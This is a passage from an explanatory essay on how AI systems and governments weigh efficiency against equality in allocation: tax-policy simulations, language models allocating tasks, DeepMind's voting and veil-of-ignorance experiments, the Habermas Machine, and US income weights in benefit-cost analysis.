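|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 46.1 | 0.873 | 40.3 | 1,856 |
| Option 2 | 49.4 | 0.815 | 40.2 | 1,988 |
| Option 3 | 42.4 | 0.971 | 41.2 | 1,746 |

The plain product selects option 3, but squaring the average changes the selection to option 2. Raising the average to an exponent of only about 1.15 is enough to cause the switch.

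The exchange rate between individual workers is more surprising. With four workers, ranked from poorest to richest, the formula for equality multiplied by productivity simplifies to

2 × (poorest) + 1.33 × (second) + 0.67 × (third) + 0 × (richest)

A coin for the poorest worker therefore raises the score three times as much as a coin for the third-poorest, and a coin for the richest adds nothing to the score. If the workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the score is 66.7, and it stays at 66.7 if the richest worker loses 10 coins. The score rewards the planner for letting the richest worker earn only if the planner can tax the earnings and share them out, or if the work creates income for others.

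The other objective averages the workers' utilities, weighting each in inverse proportion to the worker's income. Zheng and colleagues call it utilitarian, although the ordinary utilitarian rule weights everyone equally. The weights add up to 1, so they shift when incomes change, and this can make the score fall when someone gains and nobody loses. For example, if two workers have 10 and 100 coins, the score is 9.7, ignoring effort. If the richer worker's coins rise to 1,000, that worker's weight shrinks so much that the score drops to 8.9. An optimiser given this objective could therefore reject a Pareto improvement.

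### What the planner gained, and from whom

The main comparison was with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on the next coin earned at a given income:

rate = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a × e)

G is the average social weight on people above that income, a describes how incomes are spread there, and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly people's income responds to tax. In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision and nobody trades, the AI Economist learned almost the same rates as the formula gives. This is a useful check because the formula is provably right in that setting.

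In the world with trading, Zheng and colleagues report that the learned taxes beat the Saez taxes by more than 8% on the inverse-income objective and more than 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The inverse-income percentages depend on where the utility scale starts. Removing the "−1" from the utility formula would add 1.3 to every score, which would shrink the percentage gain without changing any policy's rank.

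The Saez formula did worse because it assumes that one worker's response to tax does not affect another's income. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins made the most skilled worker buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers lost income even though they earned too little to pay that rate. A standard estimate from the simulated data put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula performed best with a value of about 3. With G at 0.4 and a at 2, for example, that change would cut the tax rate from 26% to 9%. The researchers used the best-performing elasticity in the formula, so poor tuning of the formula does not explain the reported gains.

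Low-skilled workers gained most from the learned taxes. They earned 9% more from trading than under the comparison systems, and transfers from the most skilled worker to the others were 46% larger. In the first version, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), the objective was equality multiplied by productivity, and the learned taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez formula. Lower-skilled workers also ended with more coins than they did under the Saez formula, US federal rates or no tax. Equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower than with no tax, so no tax would score higher only if the objective raised productivity to a power above about 3.3.

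The ranking of the existing systems also depended on the objective. The Saez taxes always beat the US federal schedule on the inverse-income objective, but the federal schedule often won on equality multiplied by productivity, especially with ten workers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also concludes that the ranking depends on the welfare function, and on the simulation leaving out some of the ways workers could respond. The simulated workers cannot, for instance, hide income or move abroad.

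Within its assumptions, the simulation can show how much productivity falls with each gain in equality, including effects through trade that the formula leaves out. It cannot show that real people value money and effort according to the utility formula, or that they would respond to taxes as the trained workers do. Experiments with human players can test some of the behaviour, but not whether the objective is right. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not meant for real economies.

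### Language models as allocators

A language model can allocate resources without anyone giving it a formula, so researchers have to infer its trade-off from what it does. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models hand out tasks to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of differing ability. Each of the 63 simulations contained 50 questions and ran for about 100 rounds, because the allocator could reassign a question after a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues treated each task as a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counted as better off. They scored the allocators by

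(1 − Gini coefficient of tasks) × (correct answers ÷ cost)

The cost depended on the length of the recipients' answers. The table compares the models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the task to whoever has had fewest | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Give the task to one of the recipients with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best language model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
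| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (worst language model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Two of the rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly toward the utilitarian rule. All 20 did distribute tasks less equally than chance would, but even the most efficient model reached only 69.5, compared with 122.2 for the simple rule that pursued returns. A committed utilitarian allocator should have done better. Part of the explanation is that models with high ratings for general conversation tended to rely more on the ability ratings they received at the start than on the recipients' actual results. The models also received only the three latest rounds of history, which may have made it harder to learn from results.

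Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by efficiency so that no allocator could score well by sacrificing one of them entirely. The rule that chased returns still came second with a fairness of only 0.25, because its efficiency was so high. If the score squared fairness, the reported averages would put random choice ahead of all 20 models and drop that rule almost to the bottom. Rankings of this kind therefore depend on how much weight the designers chose to give fairness relative to efficiency.

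The models' own trade-offs between fairness and efficiency were easy to change. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for inequality raised their average fairness by 0.08 and lowered their efficiency by 6.3. An agency that used such a system could change who gets what by rewording an instruction, without recording a change of policy. The test covered models available in 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The recipients were programs with nothing at stake, so the experiment measured how the models distributed tasks, not whether anyone was better off.

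### Eleven losses in one score

The more goals an objective includes, the harder it is to see how much of one goal it trades for another. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a computer planner with two simulated markets in invented economies of 150 industries. One of the markets had extra mechanisms to smooth prices and cover shortages. Although the title includes the word "polycentric," the study did not include a network of regional planners.

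The test scored each system on eleven kinds of loss: unmet demand for essential goods, unmet demand overall, inequality between groups, poor quality, corruption, rights violations, failures of logistics, missed innovation, environmental damage, unstable prices and administrative cost. The total loss is

L = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₁c₁₁

Each c is a loss and each w is its weight. Fernández Salguero drew 25 sets of weights at random and gave extra weight to essential goods and rights. The planner's average loss in the ten main economies was 0.102, compared with 0.268 for the better market and 0.307 for the other market. The planner beat the better market under every set of weights and in five further economies.

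Fernández Salguero himself objects that the scales of the eleven losses are arbitrary. Suppose unmet demand can vary between 0 and 1, while administrative cost varies only between 0.1 and 0.2. With equal weights, the largest difference in administrative cost changes the total a tenth as much as the largest difference in unmet demand. Stretching the cost scale tenfold has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten, so choosing the weights at random does not remove the effect of the scales.

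The planner also won in 100 more economies with 100 sets of weights, so nothing here shows that the scales decided the result. But random draws seldom put most of the weight on one of the eleven losses, so they can miss weights that would reverse the result. Fernández Salguero suggests calculating exactly which weights favour each system, which is possible because the total is a simple sum. No weights can reverse the ranking if the planner does at least as well on all eleven losses, but enough weight on any loss where it does worse will.

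The design of the economies is a more serious problem. The program assigned 140 firms at random to 150 industries, which left 61 industries without a firm in a typical economy, and no new firm could enter. The planner set output for every industry and had a rule, which the markets lacked, for raising the supply of essential goods toward 94% of demand. In a simulated fuel shortage, 8% of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 67% under the better market. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so no weight on rights could lower its score. Fernández Salguero accepts that the results do not show planning to be better than markets. He also proposes ranking rights lexically ahead of the total score.

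### Reassigning people on past records

Simulations can also start from real records. In 2019, Amanda Kube, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler used past cases from homelessness services in an American metropolitan area to predict each household's chance of becoming homeless again under each type of service. A program then reassigned the households to minimise total predicted returns to homelessness, without changing the number of places in each service. Predicted returns fell substantially, but a significant share of households had a higher predicted chance of becoming homeless again than under their original assignment.

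Such losses occur because the number of places is fixed, so one household often has to give up a place for another to get it. Suppose household 1 has a place in a housing programme and a 30% chance of returning, while household 2 is in a shelter with a 60% chance. If they swapped, household 1's chance would be 45% and household 2's would be 25%. Expected returns would fall from 0.90 to 0.70, but household 1 would be 15 points worse off. A rule that no household's risk may rise by more than 10 points would forbid the swap, and the whole reduction in returns would be lost. With thousands of households, a computer program could look for other swaps that respect the cap, and officials could see how many extra returns would result from each level of protection.

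Records show only what happened to a household under the service it received, so every figure for a different service is a prediction. If caseworkers sent people to the housing programme because of difficulties that the records do not mention, the predicted effect of the programme may include the effects of those difficulties.

### Drawing the trade-off curve

Officials who haven't settled on an exchange rate can ask for the whole range of results. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, give a method for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Each case has a score p for the operator's profit and a score w for the change in social welfare. The system approves a case if

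(1 − α) × p + α × w ≥ 0

The weight on welfare, α, ranges from 0 to 1. A case with a profit of 2 and a welfare loss of 1 passes until α exceeds two thirds. If the scores are accurate, moving α from 0 to 1 traces the Pareto frontier between total profit and total welfare. The frontier is curved, so the first gains in welfare usually sacrifice the least profit per unit of welfare.

Rolf and colleagues applied the method to 39,817 YouTube videos. They based profit on the number of views, and quality on the predicted chance that a video promoted a debunked conspiracy theory. Giving up 0.1% of the maximum engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. At an α of 0.8, raising quality by a further 0.3% required giving up 5.2% of engagement. The small initial loss would make it hard for a company to argue that it cannot afford any improvement.

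Some fairness rules are points on a curve like this and therefore contain distributional weights. A lender that maximises profit but must keep approval rates in two groups within a set distance of each other makes the same decisions as a lender with no such rule that adds a welfare bonus for members of the disadvantaged group and a penalty for members of the other. A tighter limit corresponds to a higher α.

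Errors in the scores move the achievable curve inward. Rolf and colleagues prove that the loss, measured on the combined objective, is at most

(1 − α) × (average error in p) + α × (average error in w)

Welfare is usually harder to predict than profit, so the possible loss tends to grow as officials put more weight on welfare. In a test on harvesting abalone, a shellfish, the welfare score favoured taking older animals. A model trained on 33 examples still produced a useful curve, but with 16 examples, giving the welfare score any weight reduced actual welfare.

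Checking predictions against new cases can reveal errors of this kind. Rolf and colleagues compared their YouTube curve with 541 hand-labelled videos and found a similar shape, although the prediction model had been trained on the same videos. Such checks cannot show that avoiding conspiracy theories is the right measure of viewers' welfare, or that people would keep making the same videos once the rule changed. The curve also uses average quality, so it would look the same whether the remaining conspiracy videos were spread thinly over all viewers or reached the same few people every day.

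## Experiments in which people judge a machine's redistribution

Simulated workers respond to a tax, but their responses don't show whether people would find it acceptable. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have studied this question with human participants in several online experiments. Participants voted on redistribution rules after playing under them, chose a principle for an AI assistant without knowing whom it would help, and rated statements that a language model wrote for their group.

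### An investment game with unequal players

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play an investment game in groups of four. At the start of each round, one "head" player received 10 coins. The three "tail" players all received the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately put some coins into a common fund and kept the rest. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a rule then divided it among the players.

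The researchers compared three standard rules. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins that they contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 2 earns as much as giving 10 out of 10. The table shows how many coins players have after one round when the head player starts with 10 and each tail player with 2.

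| Rule | All contribute everything: head | All contribute everything: each tail player | Head contributes nothing: head | Head contributes nothing: each tail player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Libertarian | 16.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Under both egalitarian rules, the head player does better by contributing nothing, and the tail players then lose at least half of what they would have had. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, head players contributed less when the other players were poorer. A popular rule therefore has to share the fund without discouraging the player who supplies most of it from contributing.

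### How votes became the objective

DeepMind's system learned its rule from predicted votes. The researchers first trained neural networks on about 4,000 records from pilot games to imitate how people contribute. They then added a model of voting. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout divided by their starting coins, so each simulated player voted according to

chance of voting for rule A over rule B = σ(1.4 × (relative payout under A − relative payout under B))

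Here σ is the logistic curve, and the relative payouts are totals over ten rounds. The researchers trained a third network to set each player's share of the fund so as to win as many votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule. That rule had won a simulated tournament among the standard rules and mixtures of them. The researchers then tested the trained network on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

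The voting model contains a distributional weight that nobody chose as policy. If a player is equally likely to vote either way, one more coin raises the chance of a favourable vote to 53% for a head player with 10 coins, but to 67% for a tail player with 2. A coin given to a tail player gains almost five times as many votes. The weight reflects how people voted in the pilots, but nothing in the data shows that it is fair.

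The learned rule mostly followed the liberal egalitarian one, paying players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. People then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and voted for the rule they wanted to play under again.

| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
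|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |

The learned rule beat the first two rivals at every level of inequality. It clearly beat the liberal egalitarian rule when all players started equal, but under the greatest inequality it got 47% of the votes, which is not reliably different from a tie. Koster and colleagues also compared it with human referees, 61 former players whom they trained for about an hour to divide the fund and paid £2 for each vote they won. Of the 244 new players who tried both, 62% preferred the learned rule. The referees had given too little to tail players who contributed generously from small endowments.

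### The minority with more coins

The head player is a minority of one in each group, and the learned rule reduced the initial inequality at that player's expense. It also gave the head player a low payout more readily than the human referees did. The vote shares above combine all four players, so they don't show how the head players voted. A rule can reach 66% with every head player opposed if 88% of tail players support it. Koster and colleagues chart the head players' votes separately. Anyone judging how the rule treats the minority should look at those votes before the total.

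Another of their experiments shows why the system did not take everything from the head player. They trained a second rule on simulated players who maximised their own coins. With unequal endowments, this rule paid the fund mainly to the other three players. When real people played under it, the head player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. Overall, 57% of 736 voters preferred the original rule.

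So the head player was protected because they could withhold coins that the others needed. Group C in the ministry's case has no such power, because its ten members depend on the programme and contribute nothing that groups A and B would miss. Training a system to win votes would therefore not reward it for protecting them.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, which they call the "tyranny of the majority". They consider this danger less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest adding protections to the objective, much as laws protect minorities. Somebody would have to choose those protections and decide how much they count, yet Koster and colleagues also present the method as relieving AI researchers of the burden of choosing an objective.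 They say that their results do not support government by AI and that elected representatives should stay in charge of implementing policies.

The group later studied resources that last only if people give something back. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a system to allocate resources from a common pool. It adjusted how much it gave according to what the pool contained, and temporarily gave less to players who failed to reciprocate. Players achieved a higher total surplus than under the comparison rules. After studying the learned policy, the researchers wrote an explainable version that performed similarly and was more popular. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review this research alongside work on auctions and taxes. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep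 reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the common-pool work to networks of players and also turns the learned policy into readable rules, which depend on the available resources and each player's number of connections. People who lose under a readable rule can see why and argue against it, though they may lose just as much.

### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

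In the investment game, people voted knowing whether they were rich or poor. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested what happens when people choose before learning their position, as in the thought experiments of Rawls and Harsanyi. Five studies recruited 2,508 people, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant joined a group of four harvesting trees for a bonus, in fields ranging from sparse to dense. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would follow the principle of gathering as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields, or of helping the most disadvantaged players.

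The researchers call the second principle prioritarian, but they define it as raising the lowest outcome, which is maximin in the sense used here. They randomly assigned participants to choose either before or after learning which field they had. In four of the five studies, participants who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off.

| Study | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
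|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a 50% chance of choosing this principle to 72%. The two larger, preregistered studies give more precise estimates, both far below the first study's 9.3.

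The researchers then moved each person to a random field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The informative answers come from people whose first choice had brought them help but would now leave them without it. The table shows how many of these people in study 2 kept their original choice.

| Original choice | Chose without knowing their field | Chose knowing their field |
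|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Gather the most trees | 29% | 33% |

People who chose to help the worst-off from behind the veil were more likely to stick with that principle than people who chose it knowing their position, but there was no such difference for the maximising principle. Part of the difference may come from who chose the principle in each condition. Someone who knows they have a sparse field can choose to help the worst-off purely for their own benefit, and they lose that reason if they move to a dense field. The veil removes this motive, so the people who choose the principle behind it probably include more who believe in it. The overall effect of the veil on commitment appeared in studies 1 to 3, but not in studies 4 and 5.

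Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness explains the choices better than caution about risk. In study 1, whether a participant mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political views. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just told an assistant to help the disadvantaged is likely to mention fairness when asked why, even if they had a different motive.

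### Why the choice does not settle the rule

A choice between two options can't show which rule a person follows. In the ministry's case, someone who prefers option 3 to option 2 might be using maximin, a floor of 25, or a power mean with q = −1. These rules would lead to different choices among other options. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier laboratory studies by Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for mixed principles, which guarantee a minimum and then maximise, and they recommend offering participants more principles to choose from.

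The wording used to describe each principle probably contributed to the effect too. In study 5, participants saw the same charts of who would get what, but without the descriptions, and the effect was no longer significant, even though the charts contained everything a welfare function needs. The phrase "most disadvantaged" evokes more sympathy than a short bar on a chart. A government that ran such an exercise could influence the answer by choosing the descriptions.

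The veil does not always lead people to favour the worst-off either. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Huang, Greene and Bazerman titled *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. If people using the same procedure choose maximin in one setting and the greatest total benefit in another, their choices depend on the options as well as on their principles.

Even if everyone chose maximin in every game, this would show that people accept it, not that it is right. Harsanyi's objection, that maximin gives up large benefits to most people for a tiny gain to the worst-off, does not depend on how many people accept maximin. Weidinger and colleagues say that such evidence can inform the question of which procedure is fair but cannot settle it.

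### Statements for a divided group

A written statement can sometimes satisfy everybody, unlike a rule that divides coins, which must take from someone. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to look for such statements. Groups of four or five people in the UK each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model wrote 16 candidate statements, and a second model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each one. A welfare function combined these predictions into a score for each candidate, and the group received the highest-scoring one.

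A total of 3,211 people took part in training and testing. They preferred the system's statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time. Participants also rated the opinions written by others in their group, and they rated the system's best statement above the best of those opinions 65% of the time. When a question had divided a group, a statement won everyone's support in 41% of cases.

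To test whether leaving someone out mattered, the researchers sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling the group. Those members agreed with the resulting statement less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but did not rate its quality significantly lower. The model was therefore using the particular opinions it received, and the people left out got a worse result, as do people who don't respond to a public consultation.

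The researchers compared the utilitarian rule, Nash welfare and maximin, all of which are power-mean welfare functions. They expected each rule to do best on its own measure, but none did. In the only difference larger than chance, statements chosen by the utilitarian rule scored higher on maximin's measure than those chosen by maximin.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian rule already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters, which left little for the other rules to improve. This would happen whenever one candidate is better for nearly everyone. If five people would rate one statement 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5 and another 6, 5, 5, 4 and 3, every power mean picks the first. The measurements may also have contributed, because the second model learned from comparisons, which do not fix the zero point on each person's scale. Maximin may therefore have protected people whose scores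 only looked low. The null result is no reason to think the choice of rule is unimportant for the ministry, whose options differ mainly in who loses.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this system into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that free and rational discussion leads towards agreement. The new version replaces the welfare function with the Schulze method, a voting rule whose result is not distorted by near-copies of a candidate. The program predicts how each member would rank 16 candidate statements and applies the rule to those rankings. Members then criticise the winning statement in private, the system writes new versions that take account of the criticisms, and the process repeats.

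The Schulze method uses only rankings, so it does not measure how strongly a minority feels. Any protection for the minority has to come from how the model writes the candidates and from the round of criticism.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 participants acted as mediators after receiving training, and earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Groups chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the round of criticism.

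To measure the weight given to minorities, the researchers used a program that places any text on a line between "disagree" and "agree". They calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce a statement's position on that line. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions average 1 on the line and the minority's average 0, this increase moves the statement from 0.71 to 0.64.

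Members' own views tended to move the other way. In groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. The share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39% in the first set of experiments. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge in this way. Seeing more statements that leaned towards the majority did not predict who moved, which is some evidence that people were not simply swayed by repetition. But if a ministry chose its objective by a vote after such a discussion, the minority would on average have slightly fewer votes than before.

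The weight of 0.36 also describes a text, and acknowledging a loss in a text need not reduce the loss. All three of the ministry's groups might endorse a statement that supports option 2 and recognises group C's needs, but group C would still fall from 30 to 20.

### Tests and criticism since 2024

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several language models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. In every model's summaries, people who considered their own opinion a minority one were less well represented than others. These were ordinary summaries without votes or criticism, so the result does not contradict the Habermas Machine experiments. But it suggests that minorities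 may fare worse if the method is extended from groups of five to groups of hundreds, which Tessler and colleagues consider possible in theory.

Designers can also change how a system treats minorities through a single sentence in its prompt. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a training prompt that tells the model to summarise all opinions while "respecting the decision of the majority". This makes explicit a priority that the Habermas Machine leaves to its election and round of criticism. Neither approach tells the model to consider how much a minority stands to lose.

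Other critics question agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues partly answer this concern by pointing out that a statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing its view. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the tool gives people a secondary role.

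Approval may also depend on what people believe about the machine. In a 2025 letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it more objective than its design choices justify. People may also view a process less favourably because it involves AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey experiment with a representative German sample and describes an "AI penalty" in attitudes to deliberation that involves AI. Approval ratings are a poor objective if they change with a system's reputation while its decisions stay the same.

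### What small stakes can show

These experiments are good at exposing rules that fail once people respond to them. The rule trained on purely self-interested players looked successful in simulation but failed with real people, at a cost of a few pounds per person. An agency could use a similar test to reject a bad rule before anyone depends on it. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a rule is good, because the games leave out most of what makes a loss serious.

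In the investment game, people played for 20 to 30 minutes and earned up to £8. Every player received the same number of coins at the start of each round, whatever had happened in the last one, so losses could not build up as debts or missed schooling do. Players also tried both rules before voting, whereas a family that loses its home under one policy cannot go back and try the other. The researchers excluded games in which someone dropped out, so the results do not include any players who left because they disliked a rule.

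The harvesting game offered a maximum bonus of £1.50, which everyone received in the end, and the question about keeping one's principle concerned a hypothetical round. The 66% who kept favouring the worst-off were therefore giving up very little. The experiment doesn't show whether fewer would do so if it cost them a tenth of their income, or whether more would if they could see that the worst-off were in real hardship.

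Small stakes also make it almost impossible to estimate how much more a large loss should count than a small one. Suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. For someone with £20,000 a year, losing £5 lowers wellbeing by almost exactly as much as gaining £5 raises it, but losing £10,000 lowers it 1.7 times as much as gaining £10,000 raises it. A designer who based distributional weights on choices about a few pounds would miss nearly all of that difference.

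## Weights from official rules, past decisions and surveys

Governments regularly make decisions that impose large losses on people, and most compare the gains and losses in money. Analysts estimate how much each person would pay to get a change or to stop it, then subtract the total for stopping it from the total for getting it. The change counts as an improvement if the result is positive. This method gives every pound the same weight, whoever gains or loses it. Officials who want different weights can set them by rule, infer them from past decisions or survey the public.

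### Compensation that nobody has to pay

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that leave some people worse off. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Suppose a new road is worth $500,000 a year to drivers and costs bus users $200,000 a year in slower journeys. It passes, because the drivers could pay the bus users $200,000 a year and still be $300,000 better off.

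Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, traces the test to a problem faced by economists who refused to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. They had limited themselves to Pareto efficiency, so they could not judge most real policies. Kaldor and Hicks let them rank many more policies by imagining transfers of money between the people affected.

The best defence of the test is that different parts of government can do different jobs. A transport department can find the projects with the largest total gains, and the tax and benefit system can share out those gains, usually at a lower cost than if every department distorted its projects to help the poor. Hicks also hoped that people who lost from one decision would gain from others, so that almost everyone would be better off in the long run.

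But a transport department usually has no power to compensate anyone, and a finance ministry may never be told that compensation is due. Losses also tend to fall on poorer people, because what people would pay depends on what they have. Manski discusses a review of criminal-justice policy by the economists Dominguez-Rivera and Raphael, who point out that an analysis based on willingness to pay would recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one, where residents would pay more for protection. They still defend the method, arguing that the winners could in principle compensate the losers. The poor neighbourhood would have fewer police officers and no compensation, and the next decision would probably go against it for the same reason.

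The result can also depend on who owns what at the start. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for analysing federal regulations, distinguishes what people would pay for something from what they would accept to give it up. Suppose a park is worth $3 million to a developer. Its poor neighbours could raise only $1 million to buy it, but would want $5 million to part with it. If the neighbours hold the right to the park, the developer won't pay what they want, so the park stays. If the developer holds the right, the neighbours can't raise enough to buy it, so the developer builds. The choice made by a system that maximises total willingness to pay therefore depends on who is assumed to hold the right, as well as on people's incomes.

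### Weighting a dollar by income

A common correction multiplies each person's gain or loss by an income weight:

weight = (median income / person's income)^η

The parameter η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. If η is 1.4, a 1% rise in income makes an extra dollar worth about 1.4% less. The formula comes from a standard assumption that the wellbeing from an extra dollar is proportional to income^(−η). The weights are scaled so that a person on the median income has a weight of 1. They have the same form as the weights in a power mean, with q = 1 − η.

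| Income | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the median | 1 | 4.00 | 6.96 | 16.00 |
| Half the median | 1 | 2.00 | 2.64 | 4.00 |
| Median | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice the median | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Four times the median | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The weights can reverse the verdict on the road. Suppose the drivers have twice the median income and the bus users half of it. At η = 1.4, the drivers' gain counts as 0.38 × $500,000, or about $189,000, and the bus users' loss as 2.64 × $200,000, or about $528,000. The road now makes society worse off by about $338,000, measured in dollars for someone on the median income. It fails whenever η is above 0.66. If the drivers' gain were six times the bus users' loss before weighting, the road would pass at η = 1.2 and fail at η = 1.4, so a small disagreement about η can determine whether the road passes.

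The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weighting makes a dollar of impact represent the same amount of wellbeing whatever a person's income. An unweighted sum sets η at 0, so on this view it is not neutral. A utilitarian can accept this argument, and a prioritarian might want larger weights.

Income weights can also lead an agency to turn down a project that its beneficiaries would gladly pay for. Suppose a flood barrier would prevent $1 million of damage to homes whose owners have twice the median income, and would cost taxpayers on the median income $500,000. At η = 1.4 the benefit counts as only $379,000, so the barrier fails, even though the owners could pay the whole cost themselves and still be $500,000 better off. In *Why Office of Management and Budget's OMB Social Welfare Function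 Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, Viscusi (2024) similarly objects that weights on property losses can create large inefficiencies. If the agency can make the owners pay, it should. If it can't, it has to either forgo a barrier worth more than it costs or give a well-off group a benefit at other people's expense.

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, finds that every method of estimating η, or how the value of money changes with income, rests on strong assumptions, and concludes that officials have to use judgement to choose the weights. He adds that, at a given income, the weights should probably be smaller for older people, partly because they have fewer years left to live. Few governments would want to defend that in public, which suggests that income weights appeal partly because they leave out other differences between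 people.

### An American rule and British guidance

In November 2023, OMB published the first revision in twenty years of Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. Xie reports in *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* that the final text kept the draft's recommendations on distributional weighting. The final text gave the formula above and, as Viscusi notes, set η at 1.4. At that value, taking a dollar from someone with twice the median income to help someone with half the median is worthwhile even if 85 cents are lost in the transfer.

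The circular applied the formula to groups, using each group's median income, which can hide poor people inside an average group. Suppose a third of a region's residents have half the national median income, a third have the median and a third have twice the median. The region's median equals the national one, so its weight is 1, but the average of its residents' individual weights is 1.34. A rule that costs every resident the same amount would therefore do about a third more harm than the group weight implies.

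Analysts also have to check whether the figures they are weighting already allow for income. Agencies commonly use the same value for everyone when a policy reduces the risk of death, although richer people would pay more for that reduction. If an agency also applied the income weights to that value, saving the life of someone on half the median income would count about seven times as much as saving someone on twice the median.

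On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and restore the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe distributional effects separately. An agency using the weights in 2024 would have judged the road harmful, and an agency comparing unweighted totals a year later would have judged it beneficial, even though the road's effects were the same. A system with the weights in its code would have needed a new objective function, and if nobody had recorded where the weights came from, it might have kept using the old ones.

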